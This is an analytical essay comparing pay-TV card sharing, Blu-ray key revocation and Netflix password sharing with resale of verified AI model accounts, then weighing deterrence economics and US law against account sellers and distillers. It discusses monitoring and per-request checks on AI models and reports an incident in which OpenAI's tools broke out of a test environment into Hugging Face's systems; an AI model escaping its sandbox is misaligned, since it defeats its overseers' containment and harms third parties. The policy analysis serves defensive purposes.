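A pay television subscriber's decoder contains a smart card, which supplies the codes that unlock the programmes. At first, pirates sold copies of these cards. Unpaid viewing became very common in some countries. *Business Opportunities and Risks from Pay TV Piracy* (2005) cites a count of more than 4.1 million Italian households with pay television in 2002, of which about 1.9 million were paying for it.

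The British broadcaster Sky responded by pairing each card with one receiver, so that premium channels worked fully only when the two were used together. Sat and PC Guy's *The History of Satellite TV Piracy in the UK* credits pairing with a dramatic fall in large-scale card copying. This is a satellite installer's recollection, not a measurement, but it is plausible because a copied card was useless in another receiver.

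Sellers then turned to card sharing, which did not require copying cards. An operator keeps a genuine card and sends the codes it produces over the internet to customers' decoders. Police in Cyprus broke up one such service, according to *Joint police and industry action brings down card sharing pirate*, a notice from the Audiovisual Anti-Piracy Alliance (AAPA), an industry group. Its operators allegedly used five servers and a few legitimate cards to supply nearly 1,400 customers between October 2010 and May 2011, and earned at least €100,000.

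Card sharing means lending the use of a card on a commercial scale, and it closely resembles an AI relay. The shift from copying cards to lending their use is expected once a credential becomes hard to copy. But faster home internet connections spread in the same years and may explain as much of the change as better cards do.

Cisco, which supplied security systems to broadcasters, wrote that video piracy had consisted largely of card sharing for a decade, while suppliers made it steadily harder. Pirates then began to exchange the programmes themselves. The researchers who developed traitor tracing had set this problem aside because they expected redistribution to cost too much, but by 2018 it was cheap. The EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) estimated in *Illegal IPTV in the European Union* (2019) that 13.7 million people in the EU used illegal internet television services, and TorrentFreak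 (2019) reported that the average subscriber paid a little over five euros a month.

Police have since traced and closed some very large services. In November 2024 authorities in several countries dismantled a network that allegedly served more than 22 million users and took in over €250 million a month, AAPA reported. That would be about €3 billion a year, more than three times the EU office's estimate for all such services in the EU in 2018. The network also had users outside the EU, but the figure still needs some caution. Data seized in a 2024 operation led police to another group, which, according to Eurojust, the EU agency for judicial co-operation, offered programmes to millions of users. A further operation, from September 2025 to April 2026, broke up nine groups and led to 29 arrests, according to WinBuzzer's *Europol Operation Dismantles Illegal Streaming Networks* (2026).

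These operations show that investigators can trace large sellers and that each case can help them find the next, but not that the market shrank. *Young people leading big rise in illicit IPTV consumption, says AAPA* (Digital TV Europe, 2022) reports an industry estimate of 17.1 million users in the EU and the UK in 2021, though this may not use the same method as the 2018 figure. Without the arrests, the number might have grown faster.

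Pirates have also returned to trading in credentials. Europol reported in 2025 that they steal or buy login details from legitimate streaming subscribers and repackage the access for sale, according to TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy (Updated)*.

### Revoking the keys of disc players

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts films on Blu-ray discs, and did the same for the rival HD DVD format. It is a useful test of the theory because its designers built in both tracing and revocation. Warner Bros, Disney, Microsoft, Intel, Toshiba, Panasonic, Sony and IBM founded AACS LA, the company that runs the system.

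Every player contains secret keys, which it uses to recover a film's key from a block of data on the disc. To revoke a player's keys, AACS LA issues a new block that those keys cannot open, and studios put it on their next discs. Existing discs keep the old block, so revoked keys still open the films on them.

To make copies traceable, a disc can hold several versions of short passages of the film. Each player can decrypt only one version of each passage, so a pirated copy reveals which players could have produced it. In early 2007 researchers at Princeton found that studios were hardly using the system's tracing features. Princeton CITP's *AACS* reports that no disc they had seen contained alternative passages. All the discs also accepted the same 512 intermediate keys, and each player could compute exactly one of them. When someone published one of these keys, AACS LA could narrow the source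 to about 0.2 percent of all possible players, but that key opened every disc then on sale. If the studios had varied the keys between discs, each leak would have opened fewer films and revealed more about its source. The researchers could not explain why the studios had not done this.

Independent Security Evaluators (2005) had warned that revocation achieves nothing if producers cannot tell which player to revoke, and judged the tracing in AACS inadequate. In the first real attack, however, the keys came from software players for personal computers, and AACS LA knew which ones, so finding the source was not the main difficulty. In April 2007 AACS LA announced that it had expired the keys of the affected programs and told their users to install an update.

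The first discs that rejected the leaked keys were due in shops in late May, about three months after the first player key appeared online, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*. A few days before they went on sale, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying software to work with them. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret. AACS LA could identify that player by examining the software, but the studios could not sell discs that blocked it for at least another 90 days.

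The 90 days came from a contract. Richard Doherty of Microsoft, who was closely involved with AACS LA, said that the system "has the technical means to revoke overnight", as quoted by DVDBack23 (2007) in *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*. But the licence gave manufacturers time to fix their players and distribute the fix. Without that time, as Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out, people who had done nothing wrong would have bought new discs that their players could not read.

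A later licence, AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), still allows plenty of time when many players share the leaked key:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer answers a request to revoke the key | 15 days, plus 10 after a second notice |
| An arbitrator decides, if the manufacturer objects | a target of one month |
| AACS LA holds back the new block of data | 60 days, or up to 150 if the manufacturer is fixing players already sold |
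| Studios wait before selling discs that contain the new block | 30 days |

Even if the manufacturer agrees at once, 90 to 180 days pass before the first protected disc goes on sale. The 60-day wait does not apply to a key that belongs to a single player, because revoking it affects only one owner.

The 2007 episode is the only cycle of leak, revocation and new leak publicly documented in this much detail, and AACS LA does not seem to have published a count of later ones. Keys for several later versions of the block also circulated online. Version numbers cannot be used to work out how often AACS LA responded to a leak, because it also retires shared keys on a schedule, about 17 months after issuing them.

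In its 2012 *Comments of the Advanced Access Content System Licensing Administrator LLC*, AACS LA told the US Copyright Office that the system was robust and renewable and had "resisted easy 'hacks'". The company was opposing requests to let film-makers and teachers legally break the encryption, so it had a reason to stress the system's strength. Doherty had made a similar case in 2007, when he compared the leak to a homeowner's keys being left in the street, where the locks are still sound and the owner can change them.

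Doherty was right that the attackers had not broken the encryption. But his analogy leaves out the discs already sold, whose locks nobody can change. It also assumes the owner changes the locks before a burglar gets in, whereas SlySoft could copy the new discs before they reached the shops. The system could recover from a leak as designed and still fail to stop people from copying a particular film.

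IBM researchers Jin and Lotspiech expected leaks to continue after traitors' keys were revoked. In *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, they designed a "trace-revoke-trace" scheme, in which the data that revokes one traitor's keys must also help to trace the next. Such a scheme can keep working for as long as studios release new films, but each new leak leaves the films already on sale unprotected.

### Netflix and the second household

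Netflix resembles a hosted AI model more closely than a disc does, because its servers handle every request and it can refuse any of them. For years it tolerated customers sharing passwords with other households. In 2022 it estimated that more than 100 million households were watching on accounts that someone else paid for.

In 2023 Netflix began enforcing a limit of one household per account and let customers pay an extra fee to add someone who lived elsewhere. People who lost access could also open their own accounts, including on a cheaper plan with advertisements. By the end of June, Netflix had introduced this "paid sharing" in more than 100 countries that accounted for over 80 percent of its revenue (Netflix, 2023).

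Subscriber numbers rose sharply:

| Period | Net new subscribers | Same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | 5.9 million | a loss of 1.0 million |
| October to December 2023 | 13.1 million | 7.7 million |

Netflix ended 2023 with 260.8 million subscribers, up from 231 million a year before, according to Thurrott's *Netflix Now Has 260.8 Million Paid Subscribers*. Licensing International's *Netflix Reports Q4 2023 Financial Results* gives the figures for the last quarter of that year. Netflix gained another 9.3 million subscribers in early 2024, according to DW's *Netflix adds 9.3 million new subscribers, beats expectations*.

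The charge probably caused some of this growth, but the figures don't show how much. Netflix introduced it in most of its markets within one quarter, which left few countries for comparison. The spring of 2022 was unusually bad, so almost any result would have looked good beside it, and growth had already recovered by the end of that year, before the main rollout. Netflix also credited a strong selection of programmes for the growth. Fortune (2024) discussed the results in the context of the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors in the summer of 2023, which may have affected Netflix and its rivals differently.

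The cheaper subscription is the hardest factor to separate. It accounted for 40 percent of sign-ups by the end of 2023, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Stock Jumps 8% as Paid Sharing, Pricing Changes Drive Q4 Revenue*. Some of those customers would have joined anyway because of the price. Others may have been former sharers who would have given up Netflix rather than pay full price. Spencer Neumann, Netflix's finance chief, described growth in 2023 as "essentially all member driven" in a call transcribed by MarketBeat, and said the company's pricing work that year had focused on paid sharing. Price rises are therefore unlikely to explain the year's revenue growth, but his account does not separate the effect of detecting sharers from that of offering them a cheaper plan.

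The totals also don't measure how many sharing households began to pay, because they include new customers who had never shared and subtract everyone who cancelled. Someone whose friend paid the extra fee might not be counted as a new subscriber.

The figures do show that Netflix could restrict sharing on a huge scale without a lasting loss of customers. It made sharing inconvenient and sold a legal replacement, rather than taking sharers to court. An AI provider can similarly speed up approval for a qualified engineer who borrows a colleague's account because her own application is slow. It can also offer a limited product, as Anthropic does with Claude Security, to people who need repaired code but not direct use of the model. But it cannot sell the restricted model to people who would fail the checks, who are the buyers it most needs to keep out.

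### Where the comparison breaks

An AI provider's great advantage over a film studio is that it can end a borrower's access to a hosted model in the middle of a task, without waiting 90 days for new discs. A studio cannot get a film back once someone has copied it, and every further copy is as good as the first.

An AI provider can also see more than a broadcaster can. A satellite sends the same signal whether a card serves one home or a thousand, so the Cypriot service left no trace of its customers in the broadcaster's traffic. By contrast, all of a relay's requests appear in the AI provider's logs.

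However, an AI provider often lacks the evidence that made tracing easy for AACS LA. AACS LA could obtain SlySoft's software and work out which player's key it contained, but then needed months to make the revocation effective. An AI provider can cancel a key in seconds but may take weeks to learn that a stranger is using it, as in the Mythos Preview case. The time limits in the disc industry's licence are therefore a poor guide to how long a stranger could use a borrowed AI account.

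The most important difference is how much harm a leak does. AAPA estimated that illegal services cost European pay television providers €3.21 billion in 2021, or about €190 per user. Even if every user would otherwise have paid, a broadcaster that cuts off a user after six months has lost about €95 and may gain a customer. Netflix could tolerate password sharing for years and then turn some sharers into subscribers.

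Cancelling an account does not take back a dangerous answer the model has already given. Suppose a stranger borrows a verified account and obtains a working attack on a hospital's computers on the first day. Even if the provider cancels the account that evening, the hospital is protected only if it repairs the flaw before the stranger uses the attack, and the provider can warn the hospital only after noticing what the account was used for.

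## Economics and law: when the risk of being traced deters a seller

Even if a trace comes too late to protect the hospital, the risk of being traced may protect others by deterring other customers from lending their accounts. Economists have a standard way to work out when a penalty is large enough, and likely enough, to deter people.

### The deterrence condition

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice in which people weigh what they may gain against what they may lose. In its simplest form, the condition is that a penalty deters someone when

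p × F > G

For an account holder who is thinking of reselling access, the three quantities are:

- G, her gain, is what buyers pay her in a month, less her costs.
- p is the chance, in any month, that the provider notices the resale and traces it to her.
- F is the value in money that she places on everything she would then lose, such as the account, her professional standing, her job or her liberty.

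A one in ten chance of losing $1,000 therefore counts as a loss of $100, which would deter the seller from a $90 sale but not from a $110 one.

Becker's formula allows for people's attitudes to risk. It gives the offender's expected utility as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where p is the chance of punishment, Y is the offender's income if unpunished, f is the penalty and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. A smaller penalty is enough to deter someone who dislikes risk. Becker also showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity.

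The condition leaves out conscience and loyalty. Many professionals would refuse to sell a login even if nobody could trace it, so the condition matters mainly for the minority who would consider selling.

### A seller who earns $1,000 a month

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Alice, the verified security engineer, sells access for $1,000 a month, paid in advance, and each month the provider has a 0.25 chance of detecting her and closing her account. The account lasts 1/0.25 = 4 months on average, so she earns about $4,000. If the provider raises the monthly chance to 0.9, the average falls to about 1.1 months.

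| | Detection at 0.25 a month | Detection at 0.9 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of the account | 4 months | 1.1 months |
| Average earnings | $4,000 | $1,111 |
| Earnings minus a lost $200 subscription | $3,800 | $911 |
| Penalty needed to deter her | over $4,000 | over $1,111 |

Losing the subscription does not deter her in either case. Even if the provider caught every seller in the first month, she would already have the buyer's $1,000. If the buyer paid by the day instead, the loss would deter her only if the provider caught her within about six days, before she had earned $200.

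Her career is worth far more than $4,000, but detection would end it only if the provider established that she sold the key rather than lost it, and an employer, a licensing body or a court then acted. Suppose her career is worth $300,000 to her, and she thinks there is a 5 percent chance of losing it once the provider detects the resale. That adds $15,000 to the expected penalty, which is enough to deter her at either detection rate. If she thinks the chance is 1 percent, it adds only $3,000. With the subscription, the total is then $3,200, which deters her at a detection rate of 0.9 but not at 0.25.

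A provider can deter Alice by detecting resale more often or by making it more likely that she loses something she values if she sells. Hardware-bound credentials help with the second because they make it harder for her to blame a remote thief.

Adding harsher penalties to a contract costs little, but they also fall on people whom the provider accuses by mistake. A customer who expects to lose her career over a leaked key may hide a theft that she would otherwise have reported, and some honest engineers may decide not to apply. Penalties also have to increase with the seriousness of the offence. If Alice would lose her job just for answering one question for a colleague, the rules give her no further reason not to sell access to a stranger.

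### Who gains and who pays

When a seller shares her own key, tracing it leads to the person who profited. A verified professional has more to lose than most sellers, and her employer may lose its approval too. That risk gives her colleagues a reason to watch for sharing, but it also gives the employer a reason not to report it.

An account holder who submits questions for a buyer faces the same penalties as one who sells her credentials, but she is less likely to be detected, especially if she does it rarely. Suppose a buyer offers Alice $500 to ask a single question, and the chance that the provider traces it is one in a thousand. The penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to deter her, so losing a career worth $300,000 would not be enough, even if she were certain to lose it once traced. A seller who relays questions regularly is easier to deter because she takes the same risk every month.

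When the provider closes a victim's account, the thief loses only the income the account would have brought in. For the thief, F is close to zero unless an investigator follows the trail beyond the account, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139. Tracing is still useful because it ends the thief's access and warns the victim. Punishing the victim might make other customers more careful, but it would not deter the thief.

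If an operator opens an account under a false identity, the provider has nobody to punish. If the operator rents a real person's identity, the penalty falls on the recruit who passed the identity check, while the operator keeps most of the money. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade divided among account farms, identity brokers, token resellers and others, parts of which may exploit people who provide biometric data. A recruit who took a small one-off payment may not understand that the account is still in their name, or what a stranger might do with it, and a penalty cannot deter them if they don't know about it.

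The operator, by contrast, compares what an account earns before the provider closes it with the cost of replacing it. In the example, an account earns $1,111 even when detection is at 0.9, so an operator who can replace it for $100 will carry on. If a replacement needs an approved employer and two certified testers, it may cost more than it earns. The entry checks for the stricter tiers can therefore deter an operator even when tracing alone would not.

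### Slow harm and fast harm

Some misuse, such as distillation, takes months. CNAS (2026), a US security policy think tank, explains that a distiller can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how much. Other misuse ends as soon as the user gets one answer, such as a working attack on a particular system.

Raising the detection rate hinders long projects much more than short ones. Suppose one project needs six uninterrupted months on an account and another needs one day. If the provider has a 25 percent chance of detecting misuse each month, the six-month project has an 18 percent chance (0.75^6) of finishing before the provider closes the account. If the monthly chance of detection is 90 percent, the project's chance of finishing falls to one in a million. The one-day project succeeds about 99 percent of the time at the lower rate and 93 percent of the time at the higher one,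 assuming the provider is equally likely to detect misuse on any day of the month.

This is the main argument against using tracing as a substitute for prevention. Tracing interrupts slow misuse, but it can reduce fast misuse only by deterring sellers, and it deters only some of them. The deterrent also doesn't grow with the potential harm. Alice weighs the penalty against her $1,000, not against the damage from an attack on a hospital, and the buyer may not have told her what the access is for.

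The calculation somewhat overstates how well tracing works, because it assumes that closing an account ends the slow project. Distillers can replace the account and keep the answers they have already collected, each of which has some use in training. Tracing can make such a campaign slower and more expensive, and delay has some value in a fast-moving field. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

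AI agents may also speed up misuse. Masnick, Cushing and Gellis (2026) discuss an incident in which OpenAI's tools broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tools did what many human hackers try to do, but much faster. The incident involved no borrowed credential, but a stranger using a borrowed account to run a similar agent would need the account for less time than a person working by hand.

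### Limits on each request

Supporters of tiered access can reply that, besides checking and tracing credentials, a provider can limit what any request may do, and that those limits apply to a stranger using Alice's account as much as to Alice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, requests that looked dangerous went to an older and weaker model (Masnick, 2026). Account monitoring of the kind in the September joint advisory (summarised in Edwards, 2026, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*) also covers whoever is using the account.

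A check that runs before the model answers is much more useful against fast harm than a trace. If the check stopped half of all dangerous requests, a one-day project that needed one such answer would succeed at most half the time. Raising the monthly chance of detection from 0.25 to 0.9 reduced the same project's chance of success by only six percentage points.

But the point of a restricted tier is to relax some of these checks. A model trained to refuse almost nothing will also help someone using a borrowed account with almost anything. The reply is therefore strongest for tiers that keep some limits. GPT-5.5, for instance, would not attack a live server even for a verified defender, so someone who had borrowed the defender's account would also have been refused. Such limits also hinder honest defenders, some of whom joined the tier to avoid them.

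### What existing law can do

A contract is the simplest source of penalties. The provider can close the account without going to court, but it has to find the customer to enforce a liability clause like OpenAI's.

Criminal law could add a fine or a prison sentence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one has. It also covers trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, which carries up to a year in prison for a first offence. The law fits sharing a key better than letting others use the model without giving them the key. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), an appeals court upheld a conviction in a case where former employees had entered their old employer's database using a current employee's password, with her permission, after the employer had withdrawn their own access.

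In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), by contrast, a police officer used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By similar reasoning, Alice might breach her contract without committing computer fraud if she typed a stranger's question into her own account.

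In a ruling from the summer of 2026, another panel of the court that decided *Nosal* treated a person, not the AI agent, as the one who accesses a computer under this law. Masnick and colleagues observe that the difficult part is working out which person. If Alice runs an automated relay that forwards a stranger's prompt, a court would have to decide which of them accessed the computer.

Export law carries heavier penalties, up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, but the US government has hardly tested it on access to AI models. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was a private letter to the company. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist, told ChinaTalk that it covered both the export of the models and remote access to them, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States. An essay for the Harvard Law Review questions the order's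 legal basis. The government did not explain in the letter which military or intelligence uses the models made possible, and the rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated. That exemption would be harder to claim for a model that only a few vetted customers can use.

The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The order could have done little to deter resale anyway, because it was addressed to Anthropic and customers had no published rule to follow.

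The US government can use sanctions against people abroad. It can add companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to them, or impose sanctions for trade secret theft under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends considering both measures against distillers and those who help them. It also recommends that the White House state publicly which powers it intends to use. That would help deter sellers, who are unlikely to fear a penalty that nobody has said applies to them.

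### Proposals for new penalties

Feldman and two co-authors, writing in Lawfare in November 2026, describe reselling American models to China as illegal and argue that Washington already has the tools to pursue the resellers. But Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, thinks computer-fraud and trade-secret law are probably not enough to deal with distillation. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* separates crimes such as credit card theft from conduct that may only violate a provider's terms. Existing law clearly covers a seller who opens accounts with stolen cards, but it is much less certain whether it covers one who resells an honestly bought subscription.

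Two bills before Congress would create penalties specifically for account sellers. The House bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, and the Senate bill is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. Both define a "fraudulent account network provider", in almost the same words, as a foreign person or entity that knowingly provides accounts to users whom a model's owner excludes because they are in China, Russia or certain other countries. Both exempt services that only help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression. Both would give the government 180 days to identify distillers and account sellers, but they differ in how firmly they require it to act after that.

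| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | a committee of agencies votes on each case | the Commerce Department must add those who carried out or facilitated distillation |
| Property within US reach | the President may block it | the President must block it |
| Waiver | not needed, since the penalties are optional | allowed if the President certifies that it is in the national interest |
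| Progress | approved in committee in April, 43 to 0, according to The Lobby, a site that tracks bills | referred to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

Neither would do much about a verified American professional such as Alice. She is not a foreign person, and a buyer in Ohio is not in an excluded country, so a sale between them falls outside the definition. The government's assessment would cover only account sellers with a specified link to a country of concern or to distillation, so it could leave out an independent reseller in Singapore. If the President had blocked a relay's property, however, Alice would risk penalties under US sanctions law by supplying it with accounts.

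The bills are also written for harm that builds up over many requests. They let officials use the volume and timing of requests, or the co-ordinated use of several accounts, to infer that someone is distilling a model. These signs would not reveal a single question asked through borrowed access.

Maldonado calls the House bill a strong starting point, but wants it changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. A different proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), would raise the chance of detection instead of the penalty. AI developers are often the first to notice an attack, but uncertainty about the law discourages them from co-ordinating with competitors. The Act would give companies a legal defence if they worked together in good faith on specified AI security risks. This could deter sellers more than a longer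 sentence would, because a relay's accounts are easier to connect when several companies compare what they have seen.

### Sellers beyond the reach of American courts

Many resellers work openly in China. Based on figures in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, about a fifth of the tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude. Qian wrote in ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to curb developers' access to advanced American models. The chance that an American court will penalize these sellers is close to zero, so multiplying the penalty F by ten would add almost no deterrence.

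Sanctions reach further than courts do. The Treasury, Commerce and Justice departments have issued joint guidance, summarised by the law firm Hunton, on how American sanctions and export controls apply to people outside the United States. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that much of the force of sanctions comes from the dollar's role in international payments, but it also describes evasion through China on an industrial scale. A small reseller who is paid in yuan through a Chinese app has little property for the United States to block. Being put on the Entity List would also hurt a reseller less than an AI developer, which may need American chips. Resellers who accept dollar-linked stablecoins are more exposed, because the issuers can freeze them.

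Drawing on its research into the spyware trade, the Atlantic Council objects that lists of named companies and countries stay fixed while corporate structures change. It recommends policies that cover the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can defeat this network.

These objections are strongest for ordinary accounts, which a relay operator can obtain in many countries. To sell access to a verified tier, the operator needs an account holder who has passed the provider's checks, and that person is more likely to have a traceable employer and to live where a court will act. American prosecutors may be unable to reach an operator in Beijing but able to reach the engineer who supplied the account. But if the account came from someone recruited to rent out their identity, the person prosecutors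 can reach may be the one who earned least from the sale and understood it least.
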